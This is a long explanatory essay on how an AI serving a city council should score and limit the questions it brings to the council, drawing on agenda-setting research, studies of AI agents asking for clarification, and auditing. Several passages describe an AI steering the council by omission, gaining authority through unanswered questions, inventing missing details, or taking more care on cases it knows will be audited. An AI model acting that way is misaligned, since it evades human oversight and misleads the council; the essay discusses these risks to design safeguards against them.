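Someone also has to decide how to divide the time left for full debates. In *Coordination Committees and Legislative Agenda-Setting Power in 31 European Parliaments*, Frech and Sieberer (2023) looked for committees that do this in the parliaments of 30 countries and the European Parliament, and found them in 25 of the 31. In 17 of those 25, the committee consisted of the parliament's president, usually with deputies, and representatives of the party groups.

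The researchers looked for six powers:

- deciding which motions reach the plenary
- adding the committee's own proposals
- choosing how members vote
- dividing speaking time among the parties
- setting the long-term timetable
- calling extra sittings

A committee scored one point for each power it could use alone and half a point for each power it shared or could use only on some matters. The committees in Portugal and Switzerland scored five, those in France and Italy scored four, and Malta's scored zero.

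Rationing speaking time can save more time than any decision about which items to discuss. If the imaginary council's coordination committee capped each debate at 60 minutes, the council could hold 200 debates in its 200 hours instead of 80. If the committee divided each hour by party size, three parties with eight, five and two members would get 32, 20 and eight minutes. Each party would then choose its speakers, so a councillor who disagreed with his own party might not get to speak.

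Frech and Sieberer found that the power of these committees was only weakly linked to a parliament's size and to division between its parties, and neither link was statistically significant, even though large or sharply divided parliaments have more to coordinate and might be expected to give the committees more power. They examined formal rules, which can differ from what happens in practice. In Britain, the Backbench Business Committee controls only a small share of the Commons' time. Some parliaments protect minorities by reserving time for the opposition or by guaranteeing a motion a place on the agenda after a set period.

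The table shows how much of members' time each device takes and which errors it tends to miss. The last column is based on the rules described above, which a council could change.

| Device | Members' time | Errors that get through | Who can force a full debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting cases | A full debate on each chosen case, plus screening | Ordinary mistakes in cases of little wider importance | Four of nine justices at the Supreme Court; at the Oversight Board, the members who select cases |
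| Tacit approval | Little, unless someone objects | Errors that nobody reads, or that objectors can't get onto the agenda | Usually only the government in the Commons; normally any minister or the Commission in the EU Council |
| Acting on complaints | Depends on the number of complaints | Errors affecting people who don't know about them or can't complain | Members who take up a complaint and can get time for it |
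| General rules | One long debate, then little per case | Cases that the rule fits badly, and outdated rules | Members who can get an exception or a change to the rule onto the agenda |
| Panels and committees | Only the panel's time, unless the full body rehears the case | Results that most members would reject, and conflicts between panels | Usually a majority of the active judges in a US appeal court |

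## Rules for an AI that must limit its questions to a collective body

The imaginary city's AI has three places a month on the council's agenda. It could use all three for disputed permits, or use one to ask a general question, such as how much shade an extension may cast on a neighbour's garden, and apply the answer to hundreds of later applications. To choose, it needs to score both kinds of question on the same scale.

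### Scoring a question

Let S be the stakes in each case that the answer affects, Δ the expected improvement in the decision on each case, and N the number of cases, present and future, that the answer settles. Let λ be the shadow price of a place on the agenda, which is the value of the best question that has to give way. The priority score is

S · Δ · N − λ

If N is 1, S · Δ is the deferral gain weighted by stakes, so a single permit competes for the council's time in the same way it competed for the officers' time.

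Suppose the council has one place left and two questions are waiting. The figures are invented.

| Question | Stakes | Improvement | Cases settled | Value before the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One disputed permit | 50 | 0.3 | 1 | 15 |
| General question about shade | 1 | 0.1 | 400 | 40 |

Each question would displace the other, so the general question scores 40 − 15 = 25 and the permit scores 15 − 40 = −25. The council should take the general question, even though each of the 400 cases matters only a fiftieth as much as the disputed permit. This assumes that each question takes one debate. If the general question needs three, it is worth only about 13 per debate, and three disputed permits worth 15 each would be a better use of the time.

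The improvement is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) estimates it by simulation. The assistant lists several things the user might want and weights them by plausibility. For each one, it simulates the user's answer to a question and estimates how much that answer would improve its action. It then subtracts a penalty for asking, and asks only if there is still a gain over acting at once.

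Suppose the AI sees a 70% chance that the council would approve the disputed permit, and treats the council's decision as the right one. If the AI decides alone, it approves the permit and has a 70% chance of being right. Asking the council raises that chance to 100%, an improvement of 0.3. If the AI is also unsure whether councillors prefer brick or timber, but would approve the permit either way, asking about that has no value. Methods that ask until the AI's uncertainty falls below some level can waste questions on such points.

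On a test of household tasks, with language models playing the users, this assistant satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model specially trained to ask, and asked only about a fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct a wrong answer, acting first and waiting for a correction was often just as good as asking. A city could use this approach for decisions that an official can reverse, but if only the council can make the correction, acting first may just mean that the matter takes up a place on its agenda later.

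### When a general answer is worth less than it seems

The shade question is worth 40 only if the answer improves each of the 400 decisions by 0.1. Suppose the council replies that extensions should "respect neighbours' light". The AI still has to guess how much shade is too much, so the answer might improve each decision by only 0.03. It is then worth 12, less than the 15 for the disputed permit. The two are worth the same if the answer improves each decision by 0.0375.

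A clear answer can also do harm if the AI applies it to cases the council did not foresee. Suppose 300 of the 400 applications are for ordinary extensions, and the other 100 are for solar panels and tall hedges. If the answer improves the first 300 decisions by 0.1 each but makes the other 100 worse by 0.2 each, the total value is 30 − 20 = 10. A few important cases can also cancel most of the gain. If 398 decisions improve by 0.1 each, but two with stakes of 50 each get worse by 0.3, the total is 39.8 − 30 = 9.8.

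The AI can reduce this risk by attaching a few typical applications and one or two awkward ones to its question, and asking the council which ones its answer covers and for how long. If the council limits its answer to the 300 ordinary extensions, the question is worth 30, which is still twice as much as the disputed permit. The solar panels and hedges then need separate decisions or a question of their own.

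### Questions that compete and answers that come late

Even with perfect estimates, ranking questions one at a time can give the wrong order. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies several AI agents that share one person. Each agent lacks a piece of information, which it can look for in existing records or request from the person. The paper proves that no score based only on a question's own task always picks the right question to answer next.

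In one example, the person can answer one question per period. Each period of delay causes a loss of 4 for task A, 1 for task B and 0.5 for task C. A search of the records has a 75% chance of settling A's question and a 10% chance of settling B's, but cannot settle C's. If only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A first, for an expected total loss of 6.100 instead of 6.135. If C is waiting too, the person should answer B first, for an expected total loss of 7.360 instead of 7.650, because A's agent will probably find its answer in the records, leaving the person free to answer C next.

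Wang and colleagues therefore estimate how much each pair of tasks is delayed by sharing the person. In the simplest case, where both tasks are waiting only for an answer that the records can't supply, the penalty for sharing is the lower of the two tasks' delay penalties multiplied by the expected wait. For example, if a council has a free place in one week out of four on average, the expected wait is four weeks. If two such questions have penalties of 5 and 2 per week of delay, the penalty for sharing the council is 2 × 4 = 8. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, the method's average penalty was 0.07% above the lowest possible and 18–31% below that of three standard rules for when to ask.

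An AI choosing which questions to put to a council can evaluate every possible agenda, since there are only 120 ways to choose three questions from ten. Evaluating whole agendas also prevents double counting when two questions overlap, for example if a limit on building height would settle half the disputes about shade.

The value of an answer also depends on when it arrives. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents incomplete instructions and supplied the missing information at different points in the task. The table covers a set of tasks that required software tools and shows the share that an agent completed in at least one of three attempts.

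| When the information arrived | Goal was missing | Input was missing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Information about the goal helped most at the start, because everything the agent did afterwards depended on it. Agents that got information late about which data to use did worse than agents that got none. Some of these averages come from very few tasks, so small differences between rows mean little.

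A council that meets monthly will often answer after the AI has had to start work. The AI should therefore estimate how much an answer would improve its work if it arrived at the next meeting. This favours questions about what the council wants from projects that have not begun. If the AI has already drawn up half a traffic plan, an answer about the plan's purpose may require it to redo most of that work.

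### Decisions that belong to the council

Suppose the AI can predict with certainty how the council would vote on closing a library. Asking the council would then not be expected to improve the decision, however high the stakes, so the calculated value of asking is zero even before subtracting the attention it would use. People disagree about whether the AI should therefore leave the closure off the agenda.

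On the accuracy view, the AI should bring the council only the questions where its attention most improves decisions. The best argument for this is that if councillors spend a debate confirming what the AI would have done anyway, 400 households whose cases they don't reach get worse decisions about their extensions, without having agreed to that. People are also not always better judges than algorithms. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) cites research suggesting that algorithms may improve on biased or inattentive judges in bail decisions. Councils also delegate all the time, and their approval adds no judgment when they have no time to read the file.

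On the authority view, some decisions are legitimate only if a body that answers to the public makes them. *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025) holds that in a democracy the final decision rests with the people, however much data a machine has processed. A forecast of a council's vote differs from the vote itself because councillors may change their minds after hearing residents, and because residents can vote councillors out. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* points out that the law sharply limits government agencies even where they are more expert than Congress and the courts.

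*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) argues that a chain of authority has to end with a human decision-maker, and that the legitimacy of a "Non-Delegable Core" of government decisions depends on human authority. Rules made in advance can't adequately cover these decisions, so it is not enough that people wrote the rules the AI follows. On this argument, if an AI applies the council's old answer on such a matter to new circumstances, the council has not made the new decision, even if the result is sensible.

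*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) objects that delegating to an AI would not guarantee citizens an equal share of control, but concedes that good outcomes also count towards legitimacy. The disagreement is therefore about how much value there is in the council making the decision itself, apart from any effect on the result. Supporters of the accuracy view could add that value to a question's score as a bonus. Supporters of the authority view would reserve places for certain categories of question, which amounts to giving those questions a bonus so large that no ordinary question can outrank them.

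Reserving places makes most sense for matters such as new taxes, emergency powers and the AI's own mandate. The score depends on the AI's estimate of how well it would decide, and an AI should not gain powers based on its own estimate. This argument is much weaker for a decision about a garden wall, even if councillors once voted on those. The council should draw up the list of reserved categories itself and keep it short.

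The two sides can at least agree on how much value is lost by reserving a place. Suppose the questions waiting this month are worth 40, 15, 12 and 8. Ranking fills the three places with questions worth 67 in total. If the library takes one of the places, the total falls by 12, to 55.

In software tests, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, limited the number of questions that customer-service agents could ask, but did not count those the service's policy required, such as checking a customer's identity. A customer can usually answer one more message, but a council with room for three debates can't hold a fourth, even if the matter is compulsory.

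### More reserved matters than places

Suppose five reserved matters reach the council each month and it can decide three. After a year, 24 are waiting, and a new one will wait about eight months even if the council takes no other questions. The council can keep the pending actions on hold, narrow the AI's mandate, or delegate some of the decisions while keeping the power to take them back.

If the AI holds an action, nothing changes until the council votes. This is the safest choice when the action can't be undone and waiting does little harm, as with demolishing an old theatre. But holding favours whatever exists now, and leaving a flood barrier unbuilt can do more damage than building the wrong one. Holding also lets the backlog grow by two matters a month, so it works only for a temporary surge.

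Narrowing the AI's mandate reduces the number of matters that reach the council. If two of the five matters come from the AI's own proposals to redraw bus routes, the council can tell it to stop making them. The backlog then stops growing and the council still makes every decision, but the city loses any benefit from those proposals. Narrowing the mandate can't help with matters that arise anyway, such as floods.

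The council can use one place on its agenda to delegate a group of decisions that would otherwise take up several. For example, it could let a committee of its members approve land purchases below a set price for a year, with a report on each purchase, and the full council could take back any of these decisions. Elected members would still decide. Delegating the same purchases to the AI would satisfy the accuracy view if the AI decided as well as the committee, but the argument in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* would rule this out for any decision in the core.

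To take a decision back, the council also needs time on its agenda, and the decision must still be reversible. The committee's purchases should therefore take effect only after the next council meeting, and the council should keep some time free for recalls. Delegations should expire unless the council renews them. Twelve separate renewals a year would use a third of the council's 36 agenda places, but it could renew uncontroversial ones in a single vote.

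By default, the AI should wait for the council to decide the matters reserved for it. Otherwise, the AI would end up deciding them whenever the council's agenda was full. If the overload lasts, the council has to narrow the AI's mandate or delegate. For emergencies in which waiting is dangerous, the council should name an official in advance who can act until it meets.

### Preparing questions and handling the rest

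Before ranking its questions, the AI should merge any duplicates. If 30 applicants dispute the same parking rule, the council needs one question with N = 30, plus a list of the 30 cases so that councillors can separate any that differ. The AI should also check whether the council has already answered the question. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate computers for different kinds of users, 53% of the 609 questions concerned something the user had already stated. Only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, and the rest were unrelated to any requirement.

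Zhang and colleagues tested a remedy in which an agent checked each question against a stored record of the user's earlier answers before asking it, then approved, replaced or blocked it. With the same cap on questions, this reduced the burden on users by about 13% with little loss in task performance. It removed 20% of the least useful questions and only 5% of the most useful, while a review without this memory removed good and bad questions alike. In a shopping test, however, the memory-based review wrongly treated options listed on a product page as things the customer wanted. A city should watch for this mistake, because a planning AI could similarly treat a design in an applicant's file as something the council had approved.

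The AI can keep searching past minutes while a question waits, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. Wang and colleagues show that this option can be worthwhile even when it leads to more questions. In one of their examples, it made asking immediately the best policy, which raised the chance that the person had to answer from 50% to 75% but reduced the total cost from 3.60 to 3.55. A low question count is therefore not enough to show that an AI asks well.

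Officials can handle lesser matters, so the AI should score a question to the council by how much the council would improve on an official's decision. If an officer could improve the decision on the disputed permit by 0.25 and the council by 0.3, the council adds only 0.05. With stakes of 50, the score for sending the permit to the council falls from 15 to 2.5. The general question keeps its full score if officers know no more than the AI about how much shade the council would accept.

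Every question should state what the AI will do if no answer comes by a given date. The AI can choose this default by comparing the two possible mistakes. Suppose wrongly allowing a demolition would cost 100 and wrongly delaying it would cost 5. If p is the chance that the council would allow it, going ahead has the lower expected cost only if

(1 − p) · 100 < p · 5

which means that p has to be above about 95%. On a reserved matter, the default should be to wait or keep the existing rule, even if the AI is more confident than that. Otherwise the council's silence would work as tacit approval, and the AI could gain authority just by asking more than the council can answer.

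Finally, the AI should report the questions it didn't ask. A monthly list could give each question, the number of cases it affects and the default the AI applied, so that a councillor can request a debate on any of them. To stay readable, the list could show the ten highest-scoring questions in full and only totals for the rest. The list can't include problems that the AI never recognised as questions, so someone else also has to audit the cases the AI did not raise.

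### Asking less often without causing a disaster

One might hope that an AI could ask a lot at first and less as it learns. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, examine when this is safe if some mistakes are irreparable. In each round, the AI either acts or asks a mentor what to do. Let μ_t be the chance of avoiding catastrophe in round t, given that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through T rounds is then

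μ_1 · μ_2 · … · μ_T

Small risks compound quickly over many rounds. If each round has a 99.9% chance of being safe, the chance of getting through 1,000 rounds safely is only about 37%.

Their first result is that an AI whose rate of asking falls towards zero is, in some situations, almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the long run, even though the mentor would never cause one. In the proof, the possible cases fall into many separate groups, and the AI learns nothing about one group from an answer about another. It gets no answer about most groups, so it has to guess, and it guesses wrong too often.

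Safety becomes possible under two conditions. The mentor's way of deciding has to be simple enough to learn from examples, in a precise mathematical sense. Answers also have to carry over between similar cases. If the AI copies what the mentor did in case x′ when it faces case x, the resulting loss of safety must be at most

L · ‖x − x′‖

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the cases and L is a constant.

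The algorithm considers many possible descriptions of how the mentor decides and gives more weight to those that match the mentor's answers. In occasional rounds chosen at random, it asks the mentor and updates the weights. In the remaining rounds, it uses the weights to pick a description and looks up the action it recommends. If the mentor has taken the same action in a similar enough case, the algorithm goes ahead. Otherwise it asks. The same check would guard against using the council's answer about extensions to decide a case about a tall hedge.

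Under these conditions, the AI's chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and its rate of asking approaches zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to an AI that must also perform well, since an AI that avoids disaster by doing nothing is of little use. The paper proves that the AI's average performance can approach the mentor's while it asks less and less often.

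The guaranteed rate of asking can fall extremely slowly. In the 2024 paper, the limit on the total number of questions grows roughly as T to the power (4n + 1)/(4n + 2), where n is the number of features that describe a case. Halving the guaranteed rate takes 64 times as many cases with one feature, and about four trillion times as many with ten. These figures ignore constants and slower-growing terms, and an AI may need fewer questions in practice than the proof allows. A falling rate also doesn't cap the total number of questions. With one feature and a constant of 1, the formula would permit about 2,500 questions in a city's first 12,000 cases, compared with the council's 36 places.

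The mentor also has to answer at once and always decide in the same way, but a council answers weeks later and may change its mind after an election. In a city, officers would have to act as the mentor for most questions, within limits set by the council, and the AI would have to delay risky actions until it got an answer.

### How well AI agents ask

Most data on how real AI agents behave come from agents that work for one person. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about 500,000 sessions with its programming tool, Claude Code. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and less often to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%) or to get approval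 before acting (11%).

Asking more on harder tasks is a good sign, but Anthropic warns that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Claude itself also classified the sessions and the reasons for stopping. To judge whether an agent asks at the right moments, researchers need tasks in which they know what information is missing.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 tasks, each with three to five gaps or contradictions, most of which became visible only after the agent had started work. The agent could ask a simulated person for help, but that person answered only questions aimed at one of these problems.

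| Model | Gaps it asked about, database tasks | Relevant questions, database tasks | Gaps it asked about, programming tasks | Relevant questions, programming tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14.0% | 55.3% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.7% | 54.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.2% | 35.6% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.2% | 54.3% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

The GPT models asked too few questions, while Gemini on the database tasks and Claude on the programming tasks asked many irrelevant ones. With all the information in advance, the models completed 86–91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to ask for it, they completed 5–39%. The test is strict, because an agent can't complete a task without resolving every gap in the information. In the same study, a smaller model trained to ask better questions improved even on the kind of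 task it had not trained on.

Other experiments also found large differences between models. Gulati and colleagues let agents decide whether to ask questions in 300 sessions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked 43% of the way through the task and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 50% of the way through, too late for most questions about the task's goal. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes earlier studies in which models asked too little, especially later in a conversation, and invented missing details instead of asking.

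One cause is miscalibrated confidence. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that overconfident models act when they should defer, while underconfident ones defer cases they could handle. More reasoning doesn't necessarily help, since Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models generally asked fewer questions as they reasoned more.

Some newer models use questions much more effectively. Zhang and colleagues compared eight models by how much each unit of the user's attention improved the result, counting hard-to-read or unnecessary questions as using more attention. GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 gained 7.3 to 7.8 points per unit, and no other model gained more than 3.3. On telephone-support tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions on average and gained 5.5 points, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. In *PersonaCUABench*, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked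 questions in more than 5% of the information tasks. But asking was not reliably associated with better results there, perhaps partly because the simulated users sometimes gave answers that conflicted with the task.

Limiting questions reduces their benefit. Zhang and colleagues' agents, when capped at one, two and three questions per task, kept 49%, 71% and 80% of the improvement that unlimited questions brought, while the burden on users fell by 73%, 52% and 36% respectively. Telling the agents to ask sparingly reduced the burden by only 16%, so a council that wants a limit should enforce it outside the AI.

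The best cap depended on the model. At one assumed value of users' attention, the three most efficient models did best with two or three questions and the other five with one. All the users in these tests were simulated, and each could answer alone and immediately, so the numbers don't apply to a council. But the city could follow the same approach by giving its AI one place a month at first, and a second once the council's answers had clearly improved later decisions.

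## Who controls what reaches the decision-makers

An AI that scores questions for a council also determines which ones the council never discusses. Whoever sets the stakes and estimates behind those scores therefore has agenda power, the ability to decide which matters a body considers and in what form.

### Keeping a matter off the agenda

In a legislature, blocking a vote keeps the existing law in force. Cox and McCubbins argue in *Setting the Agenda* that the majority party in the US House of Representatives gets most of its influence this way. Critics of earlier theories had pointed out that party leaders can't easily make members vote against their own opinions or their voters'. Cox and McCubbins reply that leaders don't need to if they can prevent some votes.

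Suppose a city's rules on extensions and shop signs are each rated from 0 (strict) to 10 (lenient). The extension rule is at 3 and the sign rule is at 8, and the councillor whose views are in the middle wants both at 5. If the council votes on both rules, both move to 5. A chair who likes strict rules schedules only the sign rule, so it moves to 5 while the extension rule stays at 3. The vote went the way the middle councillor wanted, and the chair didn't have to change anyone's mind.

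Cox and McCubbins admit that a simple example like this overstates their theory, since even a strict chair would want to relax a rule that was far too strict. They also assume that overruling a chair usually takes members too much time and effort. *Setting the Agenda* quotes Dennis Hastert, then Speaker of the House, saying openly in 2003 that he wasn't comfortable scheduling controversial bills unless his own side had the votes first.

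### Making one proposal after another

An agenda setter who also writes the proposals can sometimes do much better. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a setter who makes one proposal per round. Members choose between it and the current plan, the winner becomes the current plan for the next round, and the plan left after the last round takes effect. The setter has no vote and can't commit to future proposals, and the members foresee what she will do next.

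Suppose three councillors have three meetings to decide the future of a small park. The rankings below come from the paper, but the land uses are invented.

| | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda setter | Offices | Shops | Homes | Park |
| Councillor 1 | Park | Offices | Shops | Homes |
| Councillor 2 | Shops | Homes | Park | Offices |
| Councillor 3 | Homes | Park | Offices | Shops |

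All three councillors would rather keep the park than build offices, but the city gets offices. The setter's proposal at the last meeting depends on the plan at that point. If the plan is still the park, she proposes homes, and councillors 2 and 3 vote for them. If it is homes, she proposes shops, which councillors 1 and 2 prefer. If it is shops, she proposes offices, which councillors 1 and 3 prefer.

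At the second meeting, the councillors know this. If the park is the plan, the setter proposes homes. Councillors 1 and 2 accept, because accepting leads to shops at the last meeting and refusing leads to homes. If homes are already the plan, she proposes shops. Councillors 1 and 3 accept, because accepting leads to offices and refusing leads to shops.

At the first meeting, the setter proposes homes. The councillors can foresee that accepting will lead to offices and refusing will lead to shops. Councillors 1 and 3 prefer offices to shops, so they accept. They can't save the park by continuing to refuse, because councillors 2 and 3 would swap it for homes at the last meeting.

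Ali and colleagues prove that a setter gets her favourite outcome from any starting point if every other option has an alternative that both she and a majority prefer, and if there are enough rounds. With a limited list of options and no ties in anyone's ranking, one round fewer than the number of options is enough. If majorities preferred shops to both the park and offices, the first condition would fail and the setter would have to accept shops.

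In standard models, the first condition almost always holds when a decision has three or more separate dimensions, so a setter can gain by bundling a simple question with unrelated ones. She also needs a deadline, because earlier work that the paper cites found that members constrain her severely when proposals can go on forever. The proof shows what a setter can achieve with agenda power, but not how often this happens, because it assumes idealised voters who know each other's rankings, and real councillors often don't.

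### When time is short

Palmer, in *Taking Plenary Time Seriously*, models a legislature that doesn't have time to consider every issue. A majority can accept one member's calendar and make that member Speaker, or it can leave the choice of issues to chance. On every issue that reaches the floor, policy moves to the middle member's position, so the Speaker's only power is over the calendar.

In simulations with five to nine issues, the Speaker did best when there was time for about half of them, such as five out of nine. With less time, she has to leave alone some policies she wants to change, and with more, she can't protect the ones she likes. The work is an undated academic poster, and Palmer did not test the model on the House's record.

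Most members also did better with a Speaker's calendar than with a random one, and the benefit was greatest when time was shortest. A council that can hear only three cases a month therefore has good reason to let someone choose them. Replacing the AI's ranking with a lottery would remove the bias but also most of the benefit.

### Steering by omission

A planning AI has more power than a Speaker in one respect. A Speaker who blocks a bill leaves the old law in force, but when the AI decides a permit application itself instead of passing it to people, its decision takes effect.

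Suppose the council would reverse half of the AI's disputed decisions, whether approvals or refusals. If its 36 places a year go to 18 approvals and 18 refusals, it reverses nine of each, and the number of approved projects stays the same. If all 36 go to refusals, it reverses 18, and the city gets 18 more projects, even though the councillors vote freely in both cases.

If the AI counts a wrongly refused home as much worse than a wrongly approved one, it will rank refusals higher for councillors to review, even if nobody intended that. The same happens if it overestimates how often its approvals are right. An official or supplier who wanted more building could also choose the weights to produce this ranking. Councillors can reject a bad recommendation when they see it, but they can't respond to a case they never receive.

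Ali and colleagues prove their theorem within their model, and Cox and McCubbins support their theory with the history of the House since the Civil War. Both studied human agenda setters, so the claim that an AI could steer a council by leaving things out is an inference from their work. How often an AI would do this, and how much harm would follow, are open empirical questions.

### Filling the agenda from outside

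Outsiders and opponents can influence an agenda by flooding it. In September 2015, Roberto Calderoli, a vice-president of the Italian Senate, filed 82,730,460 amendments to a constitutional reform that would have weakened the chamber. A computer program had produced them by changing letters or punctuation, according to The Local's *82 million amendments stall Renzi's reform* (2015). The rules required officials to print each one on a separate sheet, which would have taken an estimated 412 tonnes of paper.

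Calderoli withdrew about 10 million amendments, as Adnkronos' *Italy's Senate speaker says over 70 million amendments to key reform bill* (2015) reported. The Senate's president, Pietro Grasso, then threw out nearly all the rest at once. Bartolucci (2015) explains in *La composizione delle Giunte per il regolamento e il loro (scarso) coinvolgimento* that Grasso refused to receive them, on the ground that assessing them would wreck the Senate's timetable. To rule them inadmissible, he would have had to assess each one, which he estimated would take 17 years. Even 17 years of nonstop work would have allowed only about seven seconds per amendment.

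Grasso made an exception for amendments that senators had already filed in committee. About 383,500 remained, according to Blitz Quotidiano's *Senato Grasso taglia i 75 milioni di emendamenti Lega*. A senator from the governing party then proposed a "kangaroo", an amendment that rewrote the reform's first article. Passing it would automatically eliminate rival amendments and 19 secret votes that the government might have lost (Blitz Quotidiano's *Senato scontro sul canguro che cancella 19 voti segreti*).

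The millions of amendments gave Grasso a reason to use more of his power over the agenda. Opposition senators feared that a later president could cite his decision to justify rejecting a far smaller number. Several senators had urged him to consult the Senate's rules committee, but he did not. Bartolucci suggests that a few dozen well-written amendments might have had more political effect than the millions did, though the millions brought Calderoli plenty of publicity.

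### Comments and objections written with AI

Amendments that differ only by a comma are easy to spot, but newer tools can word each message differently, so a campaign looks more like thousands of people writing independently.

In June 2025, the board of Southern California's air pollution agency voted 7–5 against fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. More than 20,000 opposing comments had arrived through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI-powered campaigns, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after AI-generated flood of comments* (2026). The agency usually receives no more than a handful of comments on an item.

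Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of the newspaper's story, includes details that call for some caution. The agency asked a small sample of the supposed senders whether they had sent the comments, and only five replied. Two said they had, and three said they knew nothing about them. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of comments sent without the named person's knowledge could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%. It is also unclear what part AI played in writing the comments.

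Agency insiders thought the comments almost certainly influenced the board. But the vote might have gone the same way without the comments, because a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge in court any ban or penalty on gas appliances, and the consultant behind the campaign said that almost 40 local governments opposed the rules. In a separate Bay Area campaign, ten residents denied sending emails in their names (Los Angeles Times' *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026), an opinion article).

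Planning offices have had similar trouble. An AI-driven campaign produced at least 1,588 objections to one application in Manchester (Peters, *Drowning in AI tide*). One resident sent more than 500 apparently AI-written emails about a housing scheme in the Midlands, including a 160-page critique of a 35-page transport statement (Longwall, *How AI is slowing down the planning system*). In London, a property company's chief executive pleaded guilty to using AI-written letters from non-existent neighbours to object to the nightclub Heaven. Murray, in *Councils need to prepare for objection letters from neighbours that don't exist*, notes that the penalty was light, a conditional discharge and payments of £85 and £26.

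British planning officers have a legal duty to consider every representation, as RTPI's *Are we consulting with people* points out, so these floods use up their capacity.

Real people with real opinions can also flood decision-makers with comments. In 2026, supporters of a go-kart track in Sydney used AI to help them write 3,682 submissions to the city, where the previous record was 800 (Scully and Henderson 2026, in *Building the Canals Before the Flood*). The track's operator boasted that staff would need 45 days to read the 345,000 words. Reading them at an ordinary speed would take about 24 hours, plus time to record and answer the points. England's Local Government Ombudsman told Peters that AI can help people who struggle to put a complaint into words. A council that discarded every AI-written comment would silence some of these people.

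### Delay as a bargaining tool

Opponents can change an agenda without delaying every item on it. *Limited Obstruction* (Fong and Krehbiel, 2018) models an agenda setter who can pass any bill she has time for, and an obstructer who can delay bills but can't block them. In the paper's example, the session has two periods, and a bill takes one period, or both if the obstructer delays it.

| Bill | Value to the setter | Value to the obstructer |
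|---|---|---|
| Campaign finance | 6 | −5 |
| Gay people's right to serve openly in the military | 5 | −3 |
| Arms treaty | 3 | −1 |

Without delays, the setter passes the first two bills, which are together worth 11 to her, and the obstructer loses 8. The obstructer does better by threatening to delay only the campaign finance bill. The setter can then pass either that bill alone, worth 6, or the other two, worth 8, so she passes the other two and the obstructer loses 4. Delaying everything would be worse for the obstructer, because the setter would pass the campaign finance bill alone and the obstructer would lose 5.

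Fong and Krehbiel use this to explain why Republican senators let two bills they disliked pass quickly in late 2010. They present the case as an illustration, not a test. The result also depends on the setter believing the threat.

The same tactic could work on the city's council. In the earlier example, a general question about shade outranked a disputed permit if the question took one debate, but not if it took three. Builders who wanted no rule on shade could keep the question off the agenda by threatening to drag out the debate. An AI that ranks questions by value per debate would then reward the obstruction, so it should report when an item drops down the list because someone has made it slower to handle.

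### Checking a random sample

Random reviews of the cases the AI kept can reveal errors that nobody sent up or complained about. If 1% of kept cases are wrong, the chance that 50 random reviews find no errors is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

or about 60%. The 50 reviews would use the officers' whole capacity for a month. If officers recognise only 80% of the errors they look at, the chance of finding none rises to 67%. A clean sample of 50 is also weak reassurance, since it is compatible with an error rate of nearly 6%, or about 55 wrong decisions among the 947 cases the AI keeps each month.

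At the 1% error rate, the city needs 299 reviews for a 95% chance of finding at least one error. That would take the officers six months if they did nothing else, or five years at the five random reviews a month suggested earlier.

Sampling works much better when errors are concentrated and the auditor knows where. Suppose all the errors are in home-business applications, which make up 5% of kept cases and are wrong 20% of the time. The overall error rate is still 1%. Ten random reviews across all kept cases have about a 10% chance of finding an error, while ten reviews of home-business applications have an 89% chance.

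The AI should not draw the sample or know in advance which cases will be in it, because it could take more care over those cases. Officers should also record the direction of each error, since ten wrong approvals and no wrong refusals would suggest a bias that the error rate alone doesn't show. The council has too few places to check the sample itself. If it reviewed one random case a month, it would have an 89% chance of finding no errors in a year, even with perfect reviewers. The council should therefore have officers or an outside auditor do the checking and report to it.

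### A right to force a review

Affected people can point to errors that a small sample would miss. Their requests for review limit the AI's agenda power only if they reach a person without the AI ranking them first. If 2% of the 947 applicants whose cases the AI kept asked for a review, their cases would take 19 of the officers' 50 places. If 5% asked, they would take 47, leaving three for the cases with the largest deferral gains.

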